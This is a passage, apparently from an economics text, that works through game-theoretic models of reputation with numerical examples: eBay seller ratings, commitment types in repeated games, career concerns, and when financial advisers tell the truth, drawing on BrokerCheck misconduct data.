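Suppose that only half of unhappy buyers complain and that the site counts silence as positive. A careful seller now gets a negative on one sale in 20 instead of one in ten, and a careless one on half of all sales instead of every sale. The penalty for each negative must be twice as large to deter skimping, but careful sellers incur it half as often, so their average loss is still 0.89. Missing complaints raise the threshold, because a larger penalty requires more future profit to take away. In the example, w/c must be at least 2.54 instead of 1.27, so an item that costs 8 to send with care must be worth a little over 20. Silence from happy buyers does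 no harm, since the site counts it as positive.

If silence counts as a negative rating and half of happy buyers leave no rating, a careful seller gets a negative on 55 per cent of sales. For an item worth 21, this noise cuts the seller's profit per sale from the first-best 10.90 to 1.12. Counting silence as positive would leave a profit of 10.01.

At the time, eBay ignored unrated sales. This works as well as counting silence as positive if happy and unhappy buyers are equally likely to leave a rating, and worse if they are not. Dellarocas therefore suggested that eBay automatically give the seller a positive rating when a buyer has left none by some deadline. But he assumes that the share of buyers who complain is fixed. If the new rule made unhappy buyers less likely to complain, the threshold would rise again.

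### Why eBay buyers so rarely complain

Dellarocas uses the model to argue that eBay buyers may rarely complain because the ratings make sellers behave, which leaves few buyers with anything to complain about. In a sample of 36,233 sales that he cites, fewer than 1 per cent of buyers' ratings were negative or neutral. Some researchers took this as a sign that the ratings conveyed little information.

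He assumes that a careful eBay seller disappoints one buyer in 100, that a careless one satisfies one in 100, and that half of buyers leave no rating. If an item is worth 2.15 times the cost of care, the seller has no negatives among the last 30 ratings 81 per cent of the time. About one sale in 100 draws a negative rating, and about two in 100 ratings are negative.

That is close to what eBay's records showed, but the one-in-100 figures are Dellarocas's guesses, not measurements. Complaints would also be rare if unhappy buyers kept quiet because they feared a bad rating from the seller in return, which he does not rule out. We therefore can't tell from the number of complaints alone whether a site's sellers behave well or its buyers are afraid to complain.

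## Does it help if a few agents are honest by nature?

So far everyone has known that the seller cares only about money. Now suppose buyers think there is one chance in 100 that the seller is a commitment type, who always takes care, however profitable skimping would be. Otherwise the seller is as selfish as before. Like the greedy jeweller, a selfish seller may then gain by behaving as an honest one would.

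### Cooperation with a known end

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) used a doubt of this kind in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* to explain why people cooperate in games with a known last round. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the other gets *b*, which is less than 0. If everyone knows that both players are selfish, backward unravelling rules out cooperation.

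Kreps and colleagues added a small chance, q, that the first player can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Their argument that a selfish first player will do the same runs as follows:

1. If the first player ever does something that tit-for-tat would not, the second player knows that the first is selfish. Both then cheat until the end and get nothing more.
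2. With n rounds left, the second player can cooperate until the first one cheats. This earns n against tit-for-tat and no worse than b against a selfish player, so at least qn + b on average.
3. A selfish first player who plays tit-for-tat earns nearly as much as the second player does, so the reward for keeping up the act also grows with n.
4. Cheating earns at most a, once. If more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds are left, keeping up the act is certain to pay better.

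If a is 1.5, b is −1 and the chance of tit-for-tat is 10 per cent, the threshold is 72 rounds. It does not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds a selfish first player imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 9,928. The second player may still cheat occasionally, but the limit on the total number of rounds in which anyone cheats is also independent of the game's length. Kreps and colleagues warn that their bounds are loose, so cheating may start much later.

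Cooperation can last even if the second player knows that the first is selfish, as long as the first is not sure that the second knows. The first player keeps pretending to be honest in case the second believes it, and the second keeps cooperating because both do better that way.

The kind of doubt matters, though. If the second player suspects only that the first enjoys cooperating with someone who cooperates back, and everyone knows that the second player is selfish, both cheat in every round. If each has this suspicion about the other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

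Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the tit-for-tat model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

### The seller who retires in December

The same kind of doubt lets the parcel seller who retires in December trade for at least half of the year. Buyers still pay only if the chance of care is at least a half. In December only an honest seller takes care, so that month's buyer pays only if the chance that the seller is honest is at least a half.

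In November, a one in four chance that the seller is honest by nature is enough. A selfish seller can take care just often enough that a good parcel in November raises the chance of honesty to a half for December. The overall chance of care in November, counting both honest and selfish sellers, is then also a half. The requirement halves with each earlier month, to one in 64 in July and one in 128 in June. If buyers start with a belief of one in 100, they meet the requirement in June but not in July.

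If a seller's δ is 0.9, buyers pay every month until June, and even a selfish seller always takes care until May. From July on, a buyer who pays has only an even chance of getting a good parcel. Trade ends permanently the first time a buyer doesn't buy or gets a bad parcel.

June's buyer will buy, because the seller is more likely than not to take care in June. Suppose the chance of care were half or less. A careful parcel would then at least double the chance that the seller is honest, to 2 per cent or more, which is more than enough to win July's sale. A selfish seller would therefore be sure to take care in June, which contradicts the supposition.

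The same arithmetic resolves the chainstore paradox. Wolitzky's lecture slides *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024) give a formula for how long the threat of a price war keeps rivals away. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the chain fights every rival, and that a rival would lose as much in a price war as it would gain by opening a shop unopposed. If each town is worth more to the chain than a price war costs, rivals stay out of the first 14 of the 20 towns.

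In these examples, we chose the type of agent that gives the result. As Wolitzky points out, a small chance that the chain never fights would change nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that a theorist who can choose the odd type can get almost any result, much as in the folk theorem.

### A guarantee for the patient seller

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) calculated the least a patient player could earn, without having to work out how everyone behaves. This minimum holds in every equilibrium, whatever other types buyers consider possible, as long as they give some chance to the honest type.

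Their argument assumes that buyers see whether the seller took care even in months when nobody bought, which does not suit every seller. Suppose, then, that there is no known last month and the parcel seller packs each item in public before learning whether that month's buyer will pay. Care costs 8 either way, so a careful seller loses 8 in a month without a sale.

Now let the seller take care every month, whatever happens. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief, each careful month changes the chance that the seller is honest as follows:

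new chance = old chance ÷ chance the buyer gave to care.

The chance that the seller is honest therefore never falls while the seller takes care. A buyer stays away only if they think care is at most 50 per cent likely, so each month in which the seller takes care but makes no sale at least doubles the chance of honesty. If that chance starts at 1 per cent, six such months raise it to at least 64 per cent. The next buyer then thinks care is at least that likely and pays. However pessimistic buyers are, they can stay away at most six times.

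The worst case for the seller is that all six refusals come at the start. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes the bound as a weighted average of the best and worst payoffs. For the parcel seller, whose monthly profit is 2 with a sale and −8 without one, it is

2δ⁶ − 8(1 − δ⁶) = 10δ⁶ − 8.

When δ is 0.99, the seller is guaranteed an average of about 1.41 a month out of a possible 2. When δ is 0.9, the guarantee is −2.69, which is useless because the seller can get 0 by never taking care. The guarantee is above 0 only if δ is above 0.963.

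The table shows the guaranteed average for other starting beliefs.

| Chance that the seller is honest | Most refusals | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | none | 1.70 | 1.97 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | none | 1.41 | 1.94 |
| 1 in a million | 19 | none | 0.26 | 1.81 |

A patient seller gains a great deal from even a tiny chance of being honest by nature, because making that chance 10,000 times smaller allows only 13 more refusals. The seller must be patient, though, since at a δ of 0.9 even a one-in-ten chance of honesty guarantees the seller nothing.

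In any equilibrium, a selfish seller must earn at least what always taking care would bring, or the seller would switch to always taking care. If the seller is patient enough, this rules out the equilibrium in which nobody ever trades, which no amount of patience could rule out when buyers knew the seller was selfish. The result guarantees the seller's profit but, as Wolitzky notes, it does not imply that the seller always takes care in equilibrium. Buyers also need not end up believing that the seller is honest by nature, because they only have to expect care next time.

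Doubt about whether a firm is selfish can also restore some of the profit lost to a noisy record. Levine and Fudenberg extended their result to noisy records in 1992. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) gives an example in which a firm would earn 2 if it could commit to working hard. Suppose that high effort produces good results 90 per cent of the time and low effort 10 per cent of the time. By the paper's formula, a firm that everyone knows is selfish can earn at most 1.875, however patient it is. If there is any chance that the firm is honest, a patient enough firm can be sure of earning as close to 2 as it likes.

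### When nobody sees the care

Most sellers pack a parcel only after someone has paid for it. If a buyer stays away, nobody learns whether the seller would have been honest. The next buyer still puts the chance of honesty at 1 per cent and has the same reason to stay away, so the argument about doubling does not apply.

Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a purchase game in which the customer first decides whether to buy and the firm then decides how hard to work. Even if customers think the firm might be the honest type, there is an equilibrium in which it earns nothing. The seller who retires in December avoids this outcome because the number of months is fixed, so June's buyer can reason back from December and see that a selfish seller would want July's sale. Buyers can't reason this way if there is no last month.

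Sellers can get out of the trap by making the first purchase nearly free, as Shapiro's newcomer does by selling good quality at the price of the worst. The buyer risks little, and the seller gets a chance to be seen taking care.

### Why a good name wears off

When the record is noisy, the guarantee holds at the start, but the buyers' doubt about whether the seller is selfish does not last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that buyers eventually become almost certain that a selfish seller is selfish, in every equilibrium and however patient the seller is. They assume that any rating can follow any behaviour, that enough ratings would reveal how often the seller takes care, and that a selfish seller would skimp if a sale had no effect on later ones.

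The proof starts from the assumption that a selfish seller could keep buyers in doubt for ever. After each rating, buyers revise their estimate of the chance that the seller is honest, but a rational estimate must eventually settle. If it settles above zero, buyers must expect a selfish seller to behave just like an honest one, because otherwise they could keep using the ratings to tell the two apart. They therefore expect care in every future month and pay regardless of the latest rating.

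The seller sees the same ratings and can tell that buyers have reached this point. A bad rating would now do the seller almost no harm, so the seller skimps. Buyers can foresee this, which contradicts the idea that they expect care.

Suppose buyers are 99 per cent sure that the seller is honest. An honest seller disappoints 10 buyers in 100, while a selfish one, who skimps on 5 parcels in 100, disappoints 14. After one bad rating, buyers are still 98.6 per cent sure that the seller is honest, so the seller loses no sales. But if the seller is selfish and keeps skimping at this rate, the ratings will make the same buyers 99 per cent sure of that after roughly 1,150 sales.

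A reputation can last forever if the record is perfect. One skimped parcel would then prove that the seller is selfish, and the seller could lose all later business, so even a selfish seller may never skimp. When the record is noisy, no single rating proves that a seller is selfish. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that reputations also wear off when the seller faces a single long-term customer and cannot tell what that customer believes.

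This is consistent with the guarantee, because the two results concern different times. The guarantee is about the seller's average profit, discounted to the first day, and a patient seller can earn most of that before the reputation wears off. What happens in the hundredth year adds little to that average, but it matters to that year's buyers and to an economist studying a market of unknown age.

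A seller may still take care after buyers become convinced that it is selfish. Play settles into something that could be an equilibrium if everyone had known this from the start, and the threat of lost business can still support care in some of those equilibria. But the buyers and the seller can no longer be sure of avoiding a bad one. In one example in the survey by Mailath and Samuelson, the game in which the firm is known to be selfish has a single equilibrium outcome, in which the firm never works hard. When buyers are unsure at first, the firm earns well at the start, but in some equilibria it is almost certain to end up permanently making no effort.

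### When the seller may have changed

The proof assumes that what buyers are learning about stays fixed. In practice, a restaurant may get a new chef or a shop a new owner. Mailath and Samuelson remark that someone who has a bad meal at a favourite restaurant may conclude that something there has changed, rather than that all the earlier good meals were luck.

*Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) studies a seller who may be replaced in any period without buyers noticing. If the chance of a replacement is 1 per cent a month and one new owner in 100 is honest, the chance that the present owner is honest can never fall below about one in 10,000, however bad the record. A patient enough seller can therefore always rebuild. Rare replacements are enough because the maximum number of refusals depends on the logarithm of this chance. In the example of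 packing in public, starting at one in 10,000 allows 13 refusals instead of six.

But a seller who can rebuild a reputation may also exploit it. Mailath and Samuelson describe a version of a 2006 model by Christopher Phelan, in which buyers see exactly what the seller did and the seller's type may change. After buyers catch the seller cheating, their trust returns slowly over months of careful work, because an honest person may have taken the seller's place. A selfish seller takes care some of the time while trust is low and always cheats once trust is high.

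### Replacing the agent

Customers, voters and employers can also choose to replace an agent. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, asked whether this ensures good behaviour in the long run. In their model, a voter decides each term whether to keep the politician or draw a new one from a pool. Some politicians always work hard, and the rest are opportunists who like office but dislike effort. The voter sees only noisy signs of effort, and a politician who loses office never returns.

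Voters here keep learning after they refuse to re-elect someone, unlike buyers who refuse to buy a parcel. Somebody always holds office, and voters always see some sign of how hard that person worked.

Whether voters can discipline opportunists depends on the cost of effort, the accuracy of the signs and the politicians' patience, δ. Suppose holding office is worth 1 a term and effort costs 0.5. If the signs are right 90 per cent of the time, opportunists can be made to work in every term if their δ is at least 0.59. If the signs are right 75 per cent of the time, δ must be at least 0.8. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, even the most patient opportunists cannot be made to work in every term.

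Kartik and colleagues found that when discipline is too weak to make opportunists work all the time, every equilibrium ends with an honest politician who stays in office for good. Opportunists shirk, their records get worse, and in time voters replace them. Honest politicians can also lose office through bad luck, but each has some chance of building a record so good that voters never want to risk a newcomer, and eventually one of them builds such a record.

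When discipline could work, everyone always works hard in one equilibrium, but in others shirking never stops. In those, voters sometimes dismiss a politician with a better than average record, because they expect that an opportunist with such a record would shirk more than a new opportunist. Honest politicians also lose office this way, so voters never keep one permanently. Weak deterrence therefore guarantees that selection eventually works, but strong deterrence may prevent it.

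The result depends on some people in the pool being honest and on replacement being easy. It also doesn't establish how long voters must wait.

### Showing buyers less

Buyers also stay in doubt if they can't see far enough into a seller's past. Qingmin Liu (2011) studied buyers who have to pay for information about that past, and Mailath and Samuelson present a simple version in which each buyer sees only what the seller did last time. The simple version requires at least half of all sellers to be honest, but Liu's model does not require so many.

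In the example of the seller who packs in public and has a δ of 0.99, a buyer who sees that the last parcel was packed carefully pays, and a selfish seller then skimps. The next buyer sees this and knows that the seller is selfish, but still pays 19 per cent of the time, because a selfish seller in this position takes care half the time. One careful parcel restores the seller's good name, and the seller skimps again. This cycle repeats for ever and earns the selfish seller 1.92 a month on average, nearly as much as always taking care would earn if buyers always paid.

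In Liu's model, buyers hardly benefit from reputation, because sellers rebuild it only to exploit it. Buyers do better in a 2011 model by Mehmet Ekmekci, which Mailath and Samuelson also describe. A ratings agency sees every noisy result but publishes only one of a few possible ratings, and buyers see only the latest. Buyers trust a seller with a high rating and take a low rating to mean that the seller is being punished.

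In Ekmekci's equilibrium, the seller works hard whenever the rating is high. Punishments are rare, and a patient seller earns close to the best possible profit at every point, not just at the start. The seller's reputation lasts because a buyer who sees a high rating can't tell an honest seller from a selfish one who isn't currently being punished. If buyers saw the whole record, they would eventually learn which type of seller they faced.

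Both models add to Dellarocas's case for short records. When buyers don't know what kind of seller they face, a long history can do harm by ending the doubt that gives a selfish seller a reason to behave.

### Career concerns

People also work hard to seem able, not only to seem honest. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers would behave well because the labour market would pay them according to their records. In 1982 Bengt Holmström used a model of what economists now call career concerns to work out when this is true.

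In Holmström's model, a manager's output each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck. At the start, nobody knows the manager's ability, not even the manager. Employers see output but not effort, and each year they pay a wage equal to the output they expect. The manager gets no bonus for this year's work, so the only reason to work hard is that higher output now will make employers think the manager is more able and pay more later.

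In equilibrium, employers correctly anticipate how much effort the manager will make and subtract its effect before they judge ability. The manager still has to make the effort, because a manager who made less would look less able than they are.

Effort falls as employers learn about the manager's ability. In the first year they have little else to go on, so one good result changes their opinion a lot. After 20 years, a good result changes it much less because they have seen many others. The table shows how much an extra unit of output adds to the present value of all later wages, assuming that luck in a single year is as uncertain as ability was at the start and that the manager's δ is 0.9.

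| Year of career | Gain in later wages from one more unit of output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.32 |

The manager works until the effort of producing one more unit of output just offsets the later wages it brings. Ideally, the manager would stop when that effort is equivalent to 1, the unit's value to the employer. The manager therefore works too hard for the first three years and too little from the fourth. Fama's argument holds only on average, and less well as a career goes on.

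Holmström found that the incentive lasts if ability keeps changing, because old results go out of date and employers have to keep watching. The seller with a δ of 0.9 gets no guarantee from a 1-in-100 chance of being honest by nature, but the manager has a reason to work even if no one is honest by nature, as long as people differ in ability and employers can't see the difference.

### Being told apart from the incompetent

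Mailath and Samuelson's 2001 article *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* applies a similar idea to firms. A firm in their model is either competent, and can choose to work hard, or inept, and always does poor work. No firm is honest by nature, but a competent firm works hard to show that it is not inept.

Suppose a parcel is worth 20 if it arrives intact. That happens 90 per cent of the time if a competent seller takes care, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Buyers pay what they expect the parcel to be worth, and they expect competent sellers to take care.

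| Chance that the seller is competent | Next price after a good parcel | Next price after a bad one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.40 | 3.60 | 12.80 |
| 99% | 17.98 | 16.67 | 1.32 |
| 99.9% | 18.00 | 17.86 | 0.14 |

A competent seller has a strong reason to take care while buyers are unsure whether the seller is competent, and almost none once they are convinced. The seller then skimps, and buyers who foresee this will not pay the high price. Mailath and Samuelson rule out the boycotts of earlier sections by assuming that buyers care only about how likely the seller is to be competent. They think this assumption fits markets in which each customer sees only their own parcel, so customers can't easily agree on a punishment.

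As with honesty, the remedy is the possibility that the seller has changed. If there is some chance each month that a new owner has taken over without buyers noticing, and some new owners are inept, buyers can never be quite sure that the seller is competent. Mailath and Samuelson prove that a competent seller can then have a reason to take care every month, provided that care takes little enough effort.

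How cheap care must be depends on how often owners change. Suppose the seller's δ is 0.9 and half of all new owners are inept. If the chance of a change is 2 per cent a month, the condition in their proof is met if care costs no more than 0.9. At 10 per cent a month, care can cost up to 2.9, because buyers give more weight to each parcel. At 50 per cent the limit falls to 2.1, because the present owner is unlikely to still be there to receive the higher price.

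## Why would an adviser who will be judged later tell the truth now?

An adviser is tempted to lie, and because advice is cheap talk, lying usually brings no more expense or penalty than telling the truth. *Signaling Games* (2007) contrasts a friend's message with a doctor's diplomas and a celebrity's endorsement. A doctor who displays false diplomas risks heavy penalties, and a manufacturer has to pay for a celebrity's endorsement, but a friend can say anything, whatever the friend knows.

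A client can still learn something from an adviser they will see only once if the two have only slightly different interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the adviser then gives a true but vague answer.

Suppose an adviser knows what percentage of a client's savings should go into shares, and the client thinks every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The adviser earns a commission, so would like the client to invest 10 points more than is best. An exact recommendation would be useless to the client, because the adviser would add 10 if the client believed it, and 20 if the client subtracted 10.

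But the adviser can truthfully say "a little", meaning less than 30 per cent, or "a lot", meaning more. The client then invests 15 or 65 per cent, the middle of each range. When the right figure is 30, the adviser would like the client to invest 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The adviser therefore prefers 15 when the right figure is below 30 and 65 when it is above, and has no reason to lie. Once the gap between their interests reaches 25 points, even this rough advice is no longer credible and the client learns nothing.

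### The condition for telling the truth

Now suppose the adviser sees a new client every month and earns 100 from each, as long as clients believe the advice. If δ is 0.99, being believed from next month on is worth V = 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000.

A lie to this month's client brings in an extra G. With probability q the lie comes to light before the next client arrives, and nobody believes the adviser again. The lie therefore costs δqV on average, and telling the truth pays if

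G ≤ δqV.

This is the seller's condition with G in place of the cost of care. If every lie comes to light, the adviser will turn down any bribe or commission up to 9,900. If only one lie in four comes to light, the limit is 2,475.

The condition fails if clients can never check the advice, and it is much harder to meet if they can check it only years later, because the delay gives an adviser, like a seller, time to cheat repeatedly. If bad advice takes three years to show, the adviser can lie to 36 clients before any penalty, and the largest G that the adviser will turn down each month falls from 9,900 to about 230. Pension advice has this problem, unlike a stock tip for next week.

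Like the seller who retires in December, an adviser who will have no more clients has a V of zero, no matter how long they have been honest.

The parcel seller saves 8 by skimping on any parcel, but an adviser's G can vary widely from one client to the next. If lying to a wealthy client would bring in 20,000, an adviser with a V of 10,000 will lie even if discovery is certain. Twenty years of honest advice do not change this, because V depends only on future business. A long, clean record may even make such a large temptation more likely, since wealthy clients look for advisers who have one.

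As with sellers, the condition makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. If clients ignore everything the adviser says, the adviser loses nothing by talking nonsense, and the clients are right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it remains possible however patient the adviser is.

### The enemy who tells the truth

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a client who does not know whether an adviser is a friend, who wants what the client wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They deal with each other repeatedly, over decisions of varying importance, and after each one the client finds out whether the adviser told the truth. In this model the friend always does, so a single lie exposes an enemy for good. However, Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that an honest adviser who fears looking biased may have a reason to lie.

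A small example shows how the enemy behaves. An investor asks an analyst two questions, each about whether a share will rise or fall. Rises and falls are equally likely, and the investor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the analyst is a friend rather than an enemy. For each question the investor chooses a number from 0 (certain to fall) to 1 (certain to rise), and loses the stake times the square of the distance between that number and the right answer, which is 0 or 1. The best choice is the investor's estimate of the chance of a rise. Without advice that is 0.5, which loses a quarter of the stake. An enemy gains whatever the investor loses.

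Let the first stake be 100 and the second 1,000.

1. After the second question the analyst has no reputation left to protect, so an enemy lies.
2. The investor expects this. If the analyst has told the truth so far and then predicts a rise, the investor still sees only a 60 per cent chance of a friend and chooses 0.6. If the prediction is a lie, the investor loses 0.36 × 1,000, or 360.
3. An enemy could lie on the first question instead. If the investor fully trusts that answer, the lie gains 100. The investor then ignores the second answer and loses 250, which brings the enemy's total to 350.
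4. Since 360 is more than 350, an enemy tells the truth first and lies second. The investor can work this out, and is right to trust the first answer completely.

The first answer is true, but it isn't evidence that the analyst is a friend, because an enemy would have told the truth too. If the second stake is smaller, an enemy sometimes lies on the first question, just often enough to make lying early and lying late equally profitable. A true first answer is then some evidence that the analyst is a friend.

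| Second stake (first stake is 100) | Chance that an enemy lies on the first question | Chance of a friend after a true first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 83% |
| 500 | 19% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 60% |

An enemy with more to gain later has more reason to tell the truth now, so a true answer is weaker evidence that the adviser is not an enemy. One true answer when an enemy would have gained a lot by lying is much better evidence than many true answers on small matters.

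*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applied Sobel's theory to politics and gave spies as one example of people who must make others trust their information. Such a partnership lasts until one side exploits the other's trust, but the other side benefits until then. In the investor example, the first answer is completely reliable, even if it comes from an enemy.

An investor who can choose the stakes should avoid a sudden jump between them. Suppose the two stakes must add up to 1,100. The investor loses 240 on average if the first stake is 100 and the second is 1,000, and 250 if the order is reversed. With equal stakes the average loss is only 204, because an enemy then often lies on the first question and is found out. The average loss is smallest, about 203, when the second stake is 1.4 times the first.

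Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, also found that stakes should grow, in a model where the adviser's interests are known but the listener's are not. For example, a manufacturer who knows the state of demand recommends prices to a retailer, who may secretly prefer higher or lower ones. The manufacturer gives accurate recommendations only as long as the retailer has followed the earlier ones. A retailer with different preferences follows them for a while, because accurate information will be worth more when the decisions are bigger. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first decisions should be and the faster they should grow. Steep growth makes sense in this model because even a biased retailer and the manufacturer both gain from accurate information, whereas an investor and an enemy have no such common interest.

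### Do people see the big lie coming?

In laboratory experiments, many advisers lie even though they will be judged later. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, paired up players for 20 rounds of a version of Sobel's game. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other, or ten times in one variant. In the main version, a fifth of the senders were computers that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's answer was from the right one.

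In theory, between 8 and 18 per cent of the human senders, depending on the variant, should tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. About 25 per cent did so. They earned more than other senders, although in theory all the strategies in use should have paid equally. Most receivers who had not yet seen a lie were not especially cautious in the fifth round.

The experimenters could explain the results by supposing that three-quarters of the players reason coarsely. A coarse receiver assumes that a human sender lies half the time in every round, whatever is at stake. After four true messages in a row, such a receiver raises the estimated chance that the sender is a computer from 20 to 80 per cent, and puts the chance of a lie in the fifth round at only 10 per cent. The mistake is to treat true messages as strong evidence that the sender is a computer even when a human would have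 had little to gain by lying.

The game is harsher than most real advice, because an adviser on commission does not usually profit from every pound the client loses. But people can make the same mistake with real advisers if they count the honest answers without asking what the adviser would have gained by lying each time.

### Lies that look like mistakes

Sobel's enemy can lie only once, because the client always learns that the message was false. Most advisers work with uncertain information, so an honest one is sometimes wrong too. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to this case. The advisers include company insiders and market "gurus", who can mislead other investors with an announcement and profit from the change in price. Because their information is imperfect, they can do this repeatedly without the public ever being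 certain that they lied.

Suppose an analyst's private information is right 70 per cent of the time. An honest analyst is then wrong 30 times in 100, and one who reports the opposite of that information is wrong 70 times in 100, so a lie raises the chance of a wrong prediction by only 40 percentage points. If a wrong prediction costs the analyst L in later business, honesty is worthwhile only if the gain from lying, G, is at most 0.4 × δL, where δ is the discount factor. For an analyst whose information is right 55 per cent of the time, the limit is 0.1 × δL. Lies are harder to detect when information is poor, but investors also give less weight to a poor source, so a lie may gain less.

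Occasional lies are as hard to detect as occasional skimping. An analyst who lies on one prediction in ten is wrong 34 per cent of the time instead of 30. Readers who start 90 per cent sure that the analyst is honest would need roughly 1,180 predictions, or nearly 23 years of a weekly newsletter, to become 90 per cent sure that the analyst lies.

Benabou and Laroque concluded that limits on insiders' trading may be needed where the public cannot easily verify the truth. Such limits reduce G, the gain from lying, which helps even when q is too small for reputation to work.

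### A reputation for keeping one's word

Some advice is a promise about what the speaker will do, and clients can check promises more easily than forecasts. In the early 1990s the investment bank First Boston paid its staff lower bonuses than it had promised, and many senior people left for a rival, Merrill Lynch. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) uses this example to introduce a model of reputations for keeping one's word.

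In the model, a firm learns each period whether careful work will be cheap or expensive, then announces what it intends to do. Customers can't see the cost, but they know whether the firm has kept its word in the past. An honest firm chooses its announcements to suit itself but always does what it announced, while an opportunistic firm may not.

If a customer buys, careful work earns the firm 1 when it is cheap and loses 1 when it is expensive. If nobody buys, a firm that makes no effort earns 0. Suppose careful work is cheap three times in four. A firm with a reputation for always taking care has to do so even when it is expensive, and earns 0.5 on average. A firm with a reputation for honesty can announce when it will not take care and lose only those sales, so it earns 0.75 on average.

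But customers may not believe the announcements. If they think only an opportunist would promise careful work, an honest firm that makes the promise loses money, because it has to do the work without a sale. So honest firms don't promise it either, and customers never find out that they were wrong. In this equilibrium the firm earns 0, however patient it is.

A little uncertainty about what the firm is able to do removes this trap. Suppose the firm occasionally has no choice, because a sole contractor is too ill to do good work, for example, or an inspection forces a firm to work carefully. An honest firm must then promise careful work at least sometimes, so customers can't treat the promise as proof of dishonesty. As with the seller who packs in public, they can doubt the firm only a limited number of times. If the firm must work carefully in 1 per cent of periods and carelessly in another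 1 per cent, a patient enough firm is sure to earn at least 0.725 on average, close to the 0.75 it would earn if customers always believed it.

The same result holds if a seller works first, sees how the product turned out and then describes it to the buyer. A patient seller who might be honest is sure of a good profit if effort influences quality but does not determine it. If quality shows exactly how hard the seller worked, there is an equilibrium in which nobody believes a claim of high quality and the seller earns nothing. The noise that hides lies by Benabou and Laroque's gurus therefore helps honest sellers, because buyers can still check afterwards whether the description was true.

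### Financial advisers with public records

The United States has tried something close to the remedy in these models. Anyone can look up a financial adviser's past customer disputes and disciplinary cases in BrokerCheck, an online database run by the industry's regulator, FINRA. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used it to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015.

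Not every entry in the database is a sign of wrongdoing, so they counted only six of its 23 categories as misconduct. These include regulatory and criminal cases that went against the adviser, and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. About 7 per cent of advisers had at least one such entry, and 0.6 per cent gained a new one in an average year. The median settlement was $40,000.

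Employers reacted strongly. The table compares advisers with a new misconduct entry to those without one.

| What happened in the following year | After misconduct | Without new misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
| Of those who left, found another job in the industry within a year | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Among advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, misconduct raised the chance of leaving the firm by about 31 percentage points, so differences in turnover and misconduct between firms or places do not alone explain the gap in departures. Firms were also more likely to part with advisers whose misconduct cost more in damages.

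Other firms undid much of this discipline by hiring the offenders. About three-quarters of the offenders were still in the industry a year later. Those who changed firms joined employers that had more advisers with misconduct records and paid almost $15,000 a year less than the employers that hired other advisers leaving the same firm.

The truth-telling condition assumes that an adviser who is found out loses all of V. Here, discovery raised the chance of leaving the industry by about 18 percentage points and lowered the pay of some who stayed. Even if those who leave lose all of V, the average loss from discovery is about a fifth of V, plus the lower pay. Lying can therefore be worthwhile at a G several times smaller than the condition implies. This is a rough calculation, because some leavers would have retired anyway and others found good jobs elsewhere.

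The records predicted future misconduct well, but they did not keep offenders out of the industry. An adviser with past misconduct was about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Of the advisers with a record, 27 per cent had more than one entry, compared with the 2 per cent that Egan and colleagues would expect if misconduct were random. Clients could have avoided much harm by refusing to deal with anyone who had a record.

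Egan and colleagues suggest that many clients don't know the records exist or can't interpret them, which lets some firms profit from these clients while others compete for better-informed ones by avoiding misconduct. Misconduct was more common at firms that advised ordinary households, and in counties with more retired people and fewer graduates. In Madison County, New York, almost one adviser in three had a misconduct record, compared with one in 38 in Franklin County, Pennsylvania. Firms with more misconduct were also less likely to dismiss an adviser for a new offence, so a dishonest adviser could reduce the risk of dismissal by working for one.

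These patterns fit their explanation but do not prove it. Clients in some places may simply complain more, although the researchers checked for this and found that it did not account for the differences. The study also cannot show how many advisers were honest because of the database, since every adviser in it had a public record throughout. It does show that the penalty for a bad record was real but limited, and weakest at the firms where misconduct was most common.

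## When does concern for reputation make advice worse?

Concern for reputation can make advice worse when the right advice is also what a biased or ignorant adviser would say. Advisers who want clients to keep listening then have a reason to withhold it, even if they have no commission to earn and no wish to mislead, because giving it could make them look biased or ignorant.

### Fear of looking biased

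Morris gives the example of a social scientist who advises a policy maker on race-based affirmative action. She is not racist but has concluded that the policy is a poor remedy for racism. A racist adviser would also oppose it, so if she says what she thinks, the policy maker will suspect her of racism and discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend affirmative action, although she cares only about good policy.

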